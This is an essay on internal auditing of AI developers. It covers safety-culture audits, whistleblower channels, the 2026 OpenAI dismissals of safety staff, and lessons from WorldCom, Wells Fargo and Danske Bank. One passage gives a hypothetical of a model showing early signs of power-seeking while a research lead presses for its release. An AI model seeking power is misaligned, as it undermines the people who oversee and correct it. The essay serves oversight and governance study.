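Developers can also use external audit as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. A developer could commission a three-week test of one model and cite it whenever someone asks how the company makes decisions. Enron and Wirecard both had external auditors, and both collapsed in accounting scandals. If a company lets outside auditors read its internal audit findings and question the people who wrote them, that is a fairly good sign that it is using internal audit to complement external audit. If outsiders get less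 access after the internal audit unit opens than they had before, the company is probably using the unit as an excuse to avoid outside scrutiny.

The White House accord calls for outside assessors as well as an internal team. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

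The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars pay that depends on the result. It covers the terms on which evaluators work, but Brundage and colleagues say the field still lacks detailed, widely accepted criteria for what a developer should have to show. They want a non-profit body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the government giving final approval to its standards. By contrast, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

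Almost everyone in this debate has an interest in its outcome. Desai runs Schellman, which provides AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that assessors need accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors who work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI. Chiodo has audited AI companies, Edwards directs a consultancy, and the developers would like audits to be cheap and attract little publicity. Desai's interest doesn't undermine his main point, because anyone can read the accord and look for the missing definitions. Claims about how much auditing is enough are harder to check, so a board should be more careful about accepting them from someone who would do the work or pay for it.

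## Auditing safety culture

Auditors and outside evaluators learn about many problems from staff, who may keep quiet if they expect to suffer for speaking up. Auditors need a definition of safety culture that they can test. A workable definition is what staff do when safety conflicts with the schedule, and whether they expect managers to listen to them or punish them for raising a problem.

Safety culture is different from morale and from a company's written values. A cheerful team that likes its manager may never object to a launch date, because nobody wants to spoil the mood. Another team may argue bitterly for a week about an evaluation and then delay the release, which is safer. If a developer's website promises to put safety first, auditors can use the promise as a criterion, but it is not evidence of how staff act when a launch is close.

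### What the IIA requires

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) treats culture as a question about behaviour. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year after its publication. The institute's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) defines organisational behaviour as the "observable choices" employees make in doing their jobs and working with others. Auditors have 15 requirements to consider, which include checking whether the company monitors behaviour, whether pay rewards the behaviour it wants, and whether it protects people who report problems.

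The IIA's rules on auditing behaviour apply when the chief audit executive plans an audit of behaviour, or when auditors find that behaviour is a risk during another audit. They do not require every company to audit its culture. Auditors who leave out a requirement must record why.

For an AI developer, the main weakness of the IIA's approach is that it judges behaviour by whether it serves the company's objectives. If the main objective is to release a model before a competitor, an employee who keeps quiet about a doubtful evaluation serves that objective. Auditors should therefore also judge behaviour against the company's safety framework.

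### Methods and how people game them

| Method | What auditors can learn | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Which teams expect punishment for raising problems, and whether this is changing | Managers ask for good scores, or staff doubt that the survey is anonymous |
| Confidential interviews | What someone did about a particular concern, and why | Managers choose or coach the people auditors meet |
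| Records of delayed or overruled releases | Whether objections have ever changed a date | Staff object only by phone, or managers label an ordinary delay a safety delay |
| Exit interviews | What people say once they no longer need a promotion | Leavers want a good reference, or have agreed not to criticise the company |
| Pay and promotion criteria | What the company rewards | Managers add "safety" to the criteria and ignore it when they decide |
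| Culture questions in ordinary audits | How people behave in an area the auditors already understand | Staff pass the questions on to colleagues |

Surveys are cheap, but the people who don't answer may be the most worried. Suppose 120 of a developer's 200 researchers answer, and 108 of them (90%) say they would report a safety problem. If none of the other 80 would, the figure for all 200 is 54%.

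Interviews take a lot of time. *Leeds Building Society*, a case study from the UK's corporate governance regulator (the FRC), describes how senior auditors interviewed about 200 employees, or 15% of the staff, from the board to the branches. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so the interviews alone took about 200 to 300 hours. The employees scored their answers from 1 to 6, which made the answers easy to compare. At an AI developer, it would be more useful to ask employees what they did the last time they had a concern close to a deadline.

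If a developer has never delayed a release for safety, its models may all have been safe, or nobody may have dared to object. To find out which, auditors can look for test results that should have prompted an objection and check whether anyone made one.

People who leave a company may be frank about its safety culture. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Others may feel unable to speak openly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses the fallout that year from OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which restrict what former staff can say about a company. Auditors should therefore read any such agreement before relying on an exit interview.

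Auditors can compare the written criteria for pay and promotion with what happened to people who objected to a release. Targets can encourage behaviour that no policy permits, as sales targets did at the bank Wells Fargo. Adding a few culture questions to an ordinary audit takes little extra work. In one of the IIA's examples, auditors reviewing cybersecurity also ask whether employees feel comfortable reporting unsafe behaviour.

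### How common culture audits are and whether they predict failures

Internal auditors seem to rarely audit culture. The IIA writes that the subject "has not gained meaningful traction" in internal audit, although people widely accept that poor culture often lies behind serious control failures. The IIA does not say how many audit units audit culture.

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has much more experience. It began supervising behaviour and culture at financial institutions in 2011, after a long series of incidents at banks (DNB, 2023). Finsia, an Australian professional body for finance, reported about eight years later that a team of 13 experts had done some 100 assessments, most of which revealed patterns of behaviour that might create risks.

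That does not show that the assessments predict failures. Suppose 5 of 100 banks are heading for a scandal, and assessors find risky patterns at 60 banks, including all 5. A bank with a risky pattern has an 8% chance of a scandal, compared with 5% for banks in general. Its board would have reason to fix the pattern but little reason to expect a scandal. The method is also hard to test, because a bank that changes its behaviour after an assessment may avoid the scandal the assessors feared.

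DNB concluded in 2023 that much had improved but that boards should spend more time on reflection. For *To catch a frisbee*, Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people about the programme, including DNB staff and senior people at the institutions it supervises. Such interviews can show how the supervision works and what people think of it, but not whether it prevents failures. An AI developer's auditors should therefore use culture audits to find particular problems, and should not tell the board that a good result makes an accident unlikely.

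### An invented engagement

Suppose an AI developer made 18 releases last year, and its board asks whether staff report safety problems when doing so could delay a launch. The developer's safety framework requires anyone who doubts that a model is ready to say so before release.

In a staff survey, 84% of respondents agreed that they can raise safety concerns, but the release records are less reassuring. Staff made 24 written objections during the year, but only three in the last two weeks before a release, when about 60% of the test results arrive. If staff had objected in proportion to the results, they would have made about 14 objections in those weeks. The shortfall could have an innocent explanation, because late tests may only confirm earlier ones.

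The auditors then choose 40 people at random from the release teams and interview each in confidence. Twenty-six remember having a safety concern close to a deadline. Fifteen of them told someone who could delay the release, and 11 did not. Eight of the 11 explain that objections go to the release manager, whose bonus depends on meeting the launch date. The auditors also read the teams' release chat, which staff know is open to auditors. They find five problems that people discussed there but never reported, including a test that had stopped halfway.

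The auditors also compare promotion rates. Two of the 14 people who made the 24 objections were promoted, compared with 30% of their peers. The gap could reflect punishment or chance. If objecting had no effect on promotion, two or fewer of the 14 would still be promoted about 16% of the time. The auditors therefore mention the figure to the board as something to watch and leave it out of the finding.

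Staff noticed safety problems shortly before releases and often did not report them, because the person they had to report to would lose money from a delay. The committee that approves releases therefore made decisions without knowing about some of the problems. Because the sample was only 26 people, the share who keep quiet could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%, but even a quarter would justify a change.

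The auditors recommend that objections raised in the last two weeks before a release go to the committee's chair, who must answer each one in writing before the release goes ahead. They also recommend removing the launch date from the release manager's bonus criteria. A recommendation to "improve the safety culture" would be poor because nobody could check whether the company had followed it. Six months later, the auditors can search the chat again for unreported problems. Counting objections would be a worse test, since managers could ask staff to file trivial ones.

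### Is culture too subjective to audit?

Some people object that an audit of culture is only the auditor's impression, which is a fair criticism of an audit that gives a company 3.2 out of 5 for openness. The objection is less convincing against the example above, because there is a definite answer to whether an employee noticed that a test had stopped and whom they told. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is wary of focusing too much on culture and that the work is ultimately about behaviours.

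Employees' beliefs matter even when they are mistaken. If staff think the release manager will punish them for objecting, they may stay silent even if the manager would have welcomed their objections. Auditors can report that staff hold this belief without endorsing it.

Auditors still have to use some judgement, and two of them may disagree about whether an employee kept quiet out of fear or because the problem seemed minor. They can classify the same interviews separately and tell the board how often they agreed. The Institute of Internal Auditors had to deal with vagueness in its own draft, which drew 405 survey responses in 2025. It deleted unclear indicators and added examples, according to its *Report on the Development and Public Consultation Processes* (2025).

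### A contact for whistleblowers

Culture audits happen only occasionally, but an employee may need to report a danger between them. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He suggests the engineer could go to internal audit, which does not answer to the research lead and can take the case to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could also show them material that would be dangerous to share outside it.

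Engineers can report problems through a hotline, but someone still has to check whether the reports are true. Internal auditors may already have access to the evaluation logs and know how the release process should work. They may also notice when reports from different teams describe the same fault. Schuett adds that they could advise engineers on how to protect themselves. That could make it harder to investigate impartially, so whoever advises an engineer should not also judge that engineer's claim.

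Staff might not trust the auditors, who are employees too. In a team of four, the details of a complaint can identify whoever made it, even without a name. Auditors also cannot promise an engineer who reports a safety problem that the company won't dismiss them six months later for some other stated reason. The board could help by requiring the chief audit executive to review any proposed dismissal of someone who has recently reported a safety problem. But the executive would need to know who had made reports, which some staff would see as another risk.

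If internal audit runs the reporting channel, it cannot audit the channel independently, so an outside firm should check whether reports get answers and what happens to the people who make them. Alternatively, the compliance department could run the channel and send the auditors a copy of every safety report. That would keep the auditors independent of the channel, but an engineer making a report would have to trust the compliance department as well as the auditors.

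### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

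Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

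Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been using the email account for recruiting, with permission, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She also says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

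OpenAI replied that the three researchers had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. An employer can have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and an AI developer has good reasons to be strict about sensitive information.

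The critics believe OpenAI punished people for cooperating with outside scrutiny. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. They argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. The writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and the timing does not establish the reason for the dismissals.

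Internal auditors could test whether the policies were clear, which is the central disagreement. They could find the written rules in force on the day of each disputed message and check whether anyone had explained them to the three. They could also compare the penalties with those for other staff who had shared similar material. If a salesperson got only a warning for the same thing, the board should ask why a safety researcher lost a job. The auditors should also find out who decided on the dismissals and whether METR's work could have embarrassed that person. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which nobody had raised with the three, so auditors would check whether the three had a chance to answer every allegation that counted against them.

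The dismissals could discourage other staff from reporting safety concerns even if OpenAI's account is right, because people who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what might get them dismissed too. Auditors could compare the number of safety reports in the three months before and after the dismissals. A fall from 30 to 12 would be hard to explain by chance, but it could result from fewer releases rather than discouraged staff. Confidential interviews would help distinguish the two causes.

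Telling the auditors in advance might not have protected Korbak. If he had asked them whether he could send something to METR, they should have referred him to a manager, so that they could still audit the decision later. But the auditors could have asked everyone dealing with METR that summer which written rule governed what they could share. If the policies were still unfinished, as the letter says, the auditors could have reported the gap to the board before anyone lost a job over it.

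## When internal auditors face wrongdoing by senior managers

Auditors can ask an executive for help when junior staff break the rules, but they need the board's help when the executives who control their budget and access are hiding something. They may also have to gather their evidence before those executives notice. Auditors at WorldCom did both in 2002. Auditors at Wells Fargo and Danske Bank knew of serious problems that still went on for years.

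### WorldCom

Executives at WorldCom, an American telephone company, made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. *Report of Investigation*, by Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), is the fullest account. The board asked these three new directors to investigate, but they could not interview the main suspects.

Cynthia Cooper started WorldCom's internal audit unit in 1994. It mostly did operational audits, looking for problems such as waste, and left the accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. The unit reported in most respects to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud. WorldCom had one internal auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. The board's audit committee met for only three to five hours a year. Accountants who knew that entries were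 false did not tell the unit, partly because they thought it answered to Sullivan.

The largest part of the fraud involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its calls. A company should deduct such fees from its profit immediately, but from early 2001 Sullivan's staff recorded some of them as capital spending, as if WorldCom had built part of a network. This spread the cost over future years and, according to Time's *Cynthia Cooper the Night Detective*, turned a $662 million loss for 2001 into a $2.4 billion profit.

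The internal auditors nearly found the fraud in December 2001. During an audit of capital spending, they received a chart with $2.3 billion under "Corporate" for the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.9 billion for the group that ran WorldCom's entire network. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, emailed to ask what the corporate projects were. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got, but someone then cut the figure in the chart. The final audit report gave it as $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded "line costs", among other things. The auditors were checking operations and did not pursue the matter. In April 2002, the accountants made another false entry, for $818 million.

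By then Cooper was also suspicious because a manager in the wireless division had told her in March that head office had taken $400 million from his reserves to boost the company's profit. Andersen saw no problem, and Sullivan screamed at her when she persisted. Time reports that she cleared her belongings out of her office in case she lost her job.

In late May, Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending that the unit had planned for late 2002 or 2003. On 29 May, a manager told her team that the company's reports disagreed partly because of "prepaid capacity", an item of about $800 million a quarter that he said he did not understand. The controller, David Myers, emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit. About a week later, Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then audit only the second-quarter figures, because management had some things to "clean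 up", but she refused. A delay might have hidden the evidence, because Sullivan was planning a restructuring in which he hoped to write off the false assets.

Her team worked at night behind closed doors. She told CFO magazine that they ran so many searches that the accounting system began to crash. One auditor bought a CD burner and copied data in case someone destroyed the originals. Gene Morse, another audit manager, found the entries quickly once he could search the company's ledger, because they were enormous round numbers. WorldCom staff had repeatedly refused to let Andersen see the same ledger.

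On 12 June, Cooper told Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee. He and a partner at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen, encouraged her to continue but wanted more information. Five days later, she and Smith went from office to office in the accounting department. An accountant who had made one of the entries said she did not know what it was for, and her manager said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers then admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and said he would not create any.

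Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait before telling the rest of the committee, and Bobbitt refused. On 20 June, Sullivan argued to the committee that the costs belonged in later years, alongside the revenue they would bring in. Some directors with no accounting training found this reasonable, and the committee gave him the weekend to put his argument in writing. On 24 June, both KPMG and Andersen rejected it. The company fired Sullivan, and Myers resigned. On 25 June, 27 days after the auditors had first heard of prepaid capacity, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion from expenses to assets. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

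The auditors did this very well, but they had missed the false capital spending for over a year, and other false entries since 1999. They were also lucky with the timing. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive who had dominated the board, resigned in April 2002, and Beresford and colleagues think the directors showed no independent leadership before then. If Cooper had brought the directors the same evidence a year earlier, they might have believed Sullivan. Other employees were also close to uncovering the fraud. Robert Pierson, a director in the operations group, found the entries within minutes when he got full access to the accounts for another project.

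Cooper kept her job, and the company doubled her staff. But Time reports that, according to her colleagues, no senior executive had thanked her by the end of the year, and that some people stopped chatting to her team by the coffee maker. She later told CFO magazine that internal audit should ideally report to the audit committee on administrative matters too.

### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had about 1,100 people in its audit department. Its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. His position was much stronger than Cooper's, but his department still failed to test the part of the bank where most of the abuse was happening.

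Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes what Julian and Paul McLinko, the executive who oversaw branch audits, knew about the misconduct. In January 2013, McLinko learned that the bank's head of investigations considered dishonest selling his "#1 concern" and blamed much of it on sales goals. That autumn, the Los Angeles Times reported on the abuses, and both men received the article. In November, McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking deposits into new accounts, 30 of whom had already lost their jobs. From 2014, the bank's risk committee ranked sales conduct among its highest risks.

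The OCC accepted that a 2013 audit of the team overseeing sales conduct was adequate. In 2014, however, the auditors examined phone and online sales but not sales in the bank's more than 6,000 branches. They planned to cover sales practices in a 2015 audit of how branches opened accounts, but in October McLinko approved removing the subject. He did not tell Julian until March 2016, and reports to the audit committee in November and February still described the audit as covering "account-opening and sales practices". When the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say the department had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

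Nobody seems to have threatened McLinko. He told his staff that he wanted the branch executives to see audit as "more of a partner", and promised the head of the branch business that she would see no surprises in the reports to the board's committee. The branch business's risk officer edited a draft audit report, and some of her changes appeared in the final version. An auditor this friendly with the executives is of little use as a check on them, even if nobody orders him to drop a finding.

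The OCC charged both men in 2020. In January 2025, after a 38-day hearing, it fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million for recklessly unsafe or unsound practices. They appealed, and in April 2025 the OCC settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000 and issued cease-and-desist orders against both. The OCC had also fined a former risk executive $10 million, but it later settled that case, its last over the scandal, for no payment, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

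Julian rejects the OCC's account. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says he performed his duties fully and that the agency blamed him to distract from its own poor supervision of the bank. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had not acted on the bank's sales problems in time. Julian also points to a 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the issue and that, by focusing on audit, the agency was trying to "'pin the tail' on the wrong donkey".

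Because the cases ended in settlements, no federal court decided who was right. The small payments may mean that the OCC's evidence was weak, or only that the agency feared losing on a legal technicality, which is how Julian expected to win. The examiner's email is a fair reply to anyone who blames the auditors for the fake accounts, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that they did not test account opening in the branches, because Julian conceded much of that in his own email.

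### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Internal auditors at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, reported the problem at its Estonian branch to senior managers, who were slow to deal with it. From 2007 to 2015, the branch handled roughly €200 billion in payments for about 10,000 customers living abroad, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet countries. Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm working for the bank, wrote in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) that it expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious.

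For years, the head office believed that the branch had good controls against money laundering. The branch had its own computer system, and many of its customer files were in Estonian or Russian, so people in Copenhagen could not easily check this. In 2008, the bank decided that moving the branch onto its main system would cost too much.

Early in 2014, after a whistleblower reported suspicious customers, the group's internal auditors examined the branch. They found that staff did not know enough about who owned the customers' companies or where the money came from. KYC360's *Lessons for financial crime professionals* adds that some customers used newly formed companies, which let them avoid filing accounts. According to OCCRP's *Auditors warned Danske Bank about dodgy clients, money laundering*, the auditors wrote in February to two members of the executive board, which runs the bank, that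 the branch was clearly breaking money-laundering rules.

A consultancy found similar faults that April. But the branch did not close this part of its business until the end of 2015, nearly two years after the auditors' letter, and it closed the last accounts in early 2016. Regulators in both countries had imposed sanctions by March 2016. Danske Bank has since called its response "inadequate and too slow". Closing thousands of accounts takes longer than reversing an accounting entry, but two years seems too long.

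The auditors share the blame for the earlier years. Bruun & Hjejle conclude that every line of defence failed, including internal audit. In 2007, the Russian central bank had warned of possible crime worth "billions of rubles monthly" at the branch, so there was good reason to check the customer files seven years sooner.

### How often executives put pressure on auditors

Executives can also get an auditor to drop or soften a finding before the board sees it. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, nearly 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk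 area. The Journal of Accountancy reports that nearly a third had been asked to audit a low-risk area instead.

These figures do not measure how often auditors receive such orders, because an auditor who received one in a long career counts the same as an auditor who received one every year. An auditor with a 4% chance of facing such an order each year has a 56% chance of facing at least one in 20 years. Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, said he would not want to suggest that such pressure was commonplace. The survey also did not measure whether the auditors obeyed the orders.

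A larger survey in 2015, the IIA's *Ethics and Pressure*, produced a lower figure. It had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, and the magazine *CFO* reports that 23% said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer, and some of them may have received such an instruction too. The two results are compatible, because an executive who wants a finding removed is more likely to call the head of the audit unit, and only 26% of the people in the global survey held that position, while 44% were ordinary staff.

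Neither survey would have detected what happened at Wells Fargo if McLinko had truthfully answered that nobody had ordered him to change anything. Such surveys probably understate how often auditors soften their work to stay on good terms with executives.

### What helped and what did not

Four things should help auditors who face a dishonest executive: access to records, directors who will listen, evidence that others can check, and protection from dismissal. The table compares the cases on the first three.

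| | WorldCom | Wells Fargo | Danske Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Auditors could search a ledger closed to the outside auditor | Auditors received investigators' reports on the abuses | The branch had a separate computer system and files in Estonian or Russian |
| Who heard | The chair of the audit committee, who backed the auditors | An audit committee that wanted sales practices covered but got reassuring reports | Two members of the executive board |
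| Evidence that others could check | Huge entries with no supporting documents | Customers' consent to new accounts, which auditors did not test in branches | Files that did not show who owned customers' companies |

Protection from dismissal does not explain the results. Cooper had little protection at WorldCom but investigated anyway, while Julian had a large staff and direct access to the audit committee at Wells Fargo. The Wells Fargo case is a warning against judging an audit unit by its charter. The bank's auditors had most of what Cooper lacked, and the committee would probably have welcomed a critical report, but the auditors never did the test that would have produced one.

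At WorldCom, checkable evidence mattered most. Sullivan was far more respected than Cooper, and he had a plausible argument. He lost because he could not produce any documents and because two accounting firms told the directors that the rules did not allow what he had done. At Danske, managers received good evidence but still did not act quickly.

Three cases are a poor basis for estimating how often internal audit works, and adding more famous cases would not help much. If an auditor quietly persuades a committee to stop a scheme, the company has no reason to announce it. If the auditors and everyone else miss a scheme, it does not become public either. WorldCom's fraud could have stayed hidden if Sullivan had managed to write off the false assets.

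These missing cases can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose 100 companies each have a dishonest senior executive, and auditors stop 50 of the executives. If only five of those successes become public, along with 20 of the 50 failures, outsiders see five successes in 25 cases, a rate of 20% when the true rate is 50%. If auditors stop only ten executives, and five successes and five failures become public, outsiders see a success rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%.

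Outsiders also learn much more about some failures than others. The details about Wells Fargo are public because the OCC fought a case with more than 3,000 exhibits. Few companies' audit files get that much scrutiny.

### Executives at AI developers

An AI developer's auditors might have better access to evidence than Cooper did, because evaluations, code changes and releases all leave computer records. But an executive could ask a research lead in person to stop a test early, and the log would record only that the test stopped. Auditors would then depend on the research lead to tell them why.

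It is harder to predict whether the directors would listen. Some have the power to stop a release, but OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 showed that directors who confront a popular chief executive may lose their seats. Cooper took her evidence to the board after the company's dominant executive had left, but an AI developer's auditors might have to do so while a founder still runs the company and has the staff's support.

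Some wrongdoing at an AI developer would be as easy to prove as WorldCom's. If an executive tells the board that a test took place when it did not, auditors can check. But an executive may do more damage by making a reckless decision that looks like a reasonable judgement. For example, evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and the chief executive may always side with the more optimistic ones. Auditors could not prove that this is wrong by pointing to something like a missing invoice.

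AI companies also write their own safety rules. Sullivan could not change the accounting standards that KPMG and Andersen relied on, but an AI executive may be able to change the company's safety framework. Suppose the framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or higher. A new model scores 22%, and a week later the company raises the limit to 25%. The executive can argue that the old limit was too cautious, and may be right. An auditor who calls the new limit unsafe will end up in a technical argument that the board cannot settle.

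The auditor would do better to report what the records can prove: that the company raised the limit after seeing the result, who asked for the change, and whether anyone had criticised the old limit beforehand. As with errors in board papers, a run of changes in one direction, such as six in two years that all let a release go ahead, deserves an explanation. Such a pattern would be easier to notice if the board had to approve every change to a limit.

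The directors may need a technical opinion from someone the chief executive did not choose. KPMG provided one at WorldCom, and because it had only just become the company's auditor, it had no past audits there to defend. An AI developer's board could give its audit committee a budget to hire an outside evaluator without management's consent. It should do this before any suspicion arises, since an executive under suspicion would have a motive to object to the cost.

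Auditors at an AI developer would also find it harder to work in secret. An auditor who copied evaluation records onto a disc at night, as Cooper's colleague did with accounting data, could be breaking an important security rule, and the company could dismiss them for that alone. The board should give the unit its own secure storage, whose contents executives cannot read or delete, and authorise the chief audit executive to copy records there without asking permission. The security team would still need to protect the system, but alerts about the auditors' searches, like recordings from a clean room, should go to someone the executives do not control.

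## Whether AI developers have internal audit of safety

A supportive board and secure audit records help only if a company has internal auditors who examine safety. Microsoft has said publicly that its AI safety framework is subject to internal audit. For most other leading developers, public documents don't make clear whether internal auditors examine safety. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, but they could do so without creating an internal audit function.

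### Four claims that are easy to confuse

An AI developer that says it has internal audit may mean a unit that audits its finances, such as revenue and suppliers' invoices, and that may never examine its models. The charter of the board's audit committee or an annual report describing the unit's work is good evidence that such a unit exists. A job advertisement is weaker evidence, since the company may not have hired anyone.

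A developer's internal audit unit may also cover safety. The best evidence that it does would be an audit plan that lists subjects such as capability evaluations, or a safety problem that the auditors reported and the company then fixed. Companies seldom publish either, so outsiders usually rely on a sentence in a safety framework or a job advertisement for auditors who understand AI models. These sources show that auditors may look at safety, but not that they have.

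The developer may instead mean another internal check, such as a risk team or a committee that reviews evaluations, which safety frameworks often describe. These checks count as internal audit only if the people doing them are independent of management and report to the board. To judge that, an outsider would need to know who appoints those people and who can cut their budget.

An AI developer may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard requires internal audits, but a hired consultant can do them. The certificate is easy to verify, though it may cover a single product and leave out the training of new models.

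It is much harder to establish that a company has no internal audit of safety. The company might admit this in a prospectus, or a former executive might testify to it. An outsider who searches and finds nothing learns little, because the company may call the unit something else, such as "assurance", or may never have mentioned it.

### Nine companies

The table gives the year of the evidence in brackets. "No public evidence" means that a researcher looked for an internal audit team and found no sign of one. "Unknown" means that the evidence does not show whether the company has one. A company with either label may still have such a team.

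| Company | Internal audit of finances | Internal audit of safety | Another internal check on safety | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public evidence (2023) | No public evidence (2023) | An officer responsible for the safety framework (2024) | Yes (2025) |
| OpenAI | No public evidence (2023) | No public evidence (2023) | A group that assesses each model's risks (2026) | Unknown |
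| Google | Yes, at its parent Alphabet (2023) | No public evidence at Google DeepMind (2023) | Internal review councils (2025) | Some cloud services (2025) |
| Meta | Yes (2023) | Unknown | New team promised (2026) | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | New team promised (2026) | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Yes (2023) | Yes, according to its safety framework (2025) | Executives who review test results (2025) | Some products (2025) |
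| Amazon | Yes (2025) | Unknown | Senior leaders who review safeguards (2025) | Some cloud services (2024) |
| Nvidia | Yes (2025) | Unknown | New team promised (2026) | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest evidence of internal audit of safety comes from Microsoft. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 is subject to the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors may therefore check the framework, but this does not establish how often they have done so, whether they understood the evaluations, or what they found.

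The 2023 entries come from Schuett's search of public documents and are now old. Anthropic has since listed on Nasdaq and has probably hired financial auditors, because companies preparing to sell shares to the public expect close scrutiny of their accounts. This is a guess, however, and hiring them would be little evidence that Anthropic has internal audit of safety. Alphabet's audit unit could examine Google DeepMind's evaluations even if DeepMind has no auditors of its own.

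The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework also committed the company to hiring a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed the framework's main procedures. This overlaps with internal audit, but a yearly reviewer would find it harder than internal auditors to notice that staff had stopped following a procedure between reviews.

xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so an outsider would have to find out whether SpaceX has an audit unit and whether that unit covers xAI. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Hong Kong's governance code expects a listed company to have an internal audit function or explain each year why it does not. This makes a financial audit unit likely at Alibaba, but the code does not settle whether its auditors look at Qwen.

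The table is consistent with Gomez and colleagues, who found little evidence of assurance on safety frameworks in December 2025. Even Microsoft's entry is consistent with this, since a company can make its framework subject to audit without publishing any results.

### What the ratings measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks. In assessing risk governance, it gives credit for an internal audit function involved in AI governance and, separately, for the use of external auditors. In late 2025 it published scores for 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, with totals ranging from 8% to 35%. The totals also cover subjects such as how a company identifies risks and sets thresholds, so a low total does not show that a company lacks internal auditors.

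The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, graded eight companies in December 2025 and gave none higher than a C+. It grades broad areas, including safety frameworks and governance, and has no separate grade for internal audit.

Both ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that never mentions its ten safety auditors could score worse than one that publishes a good description of a two-person team. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what companies have promised than of the audit functions they have in place. They still give developers a reason to disclose more, because describing an existing audit unit takes very little effort and could raise a score.

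### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. According to Lipton and colleagues, the function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's "risk management processes and systems of internal control". A company can outsource the entire function to a firm other than its external financial auditor. A newly listed company has a year to comply, and during that year its audit committee should review management's plans for the function.

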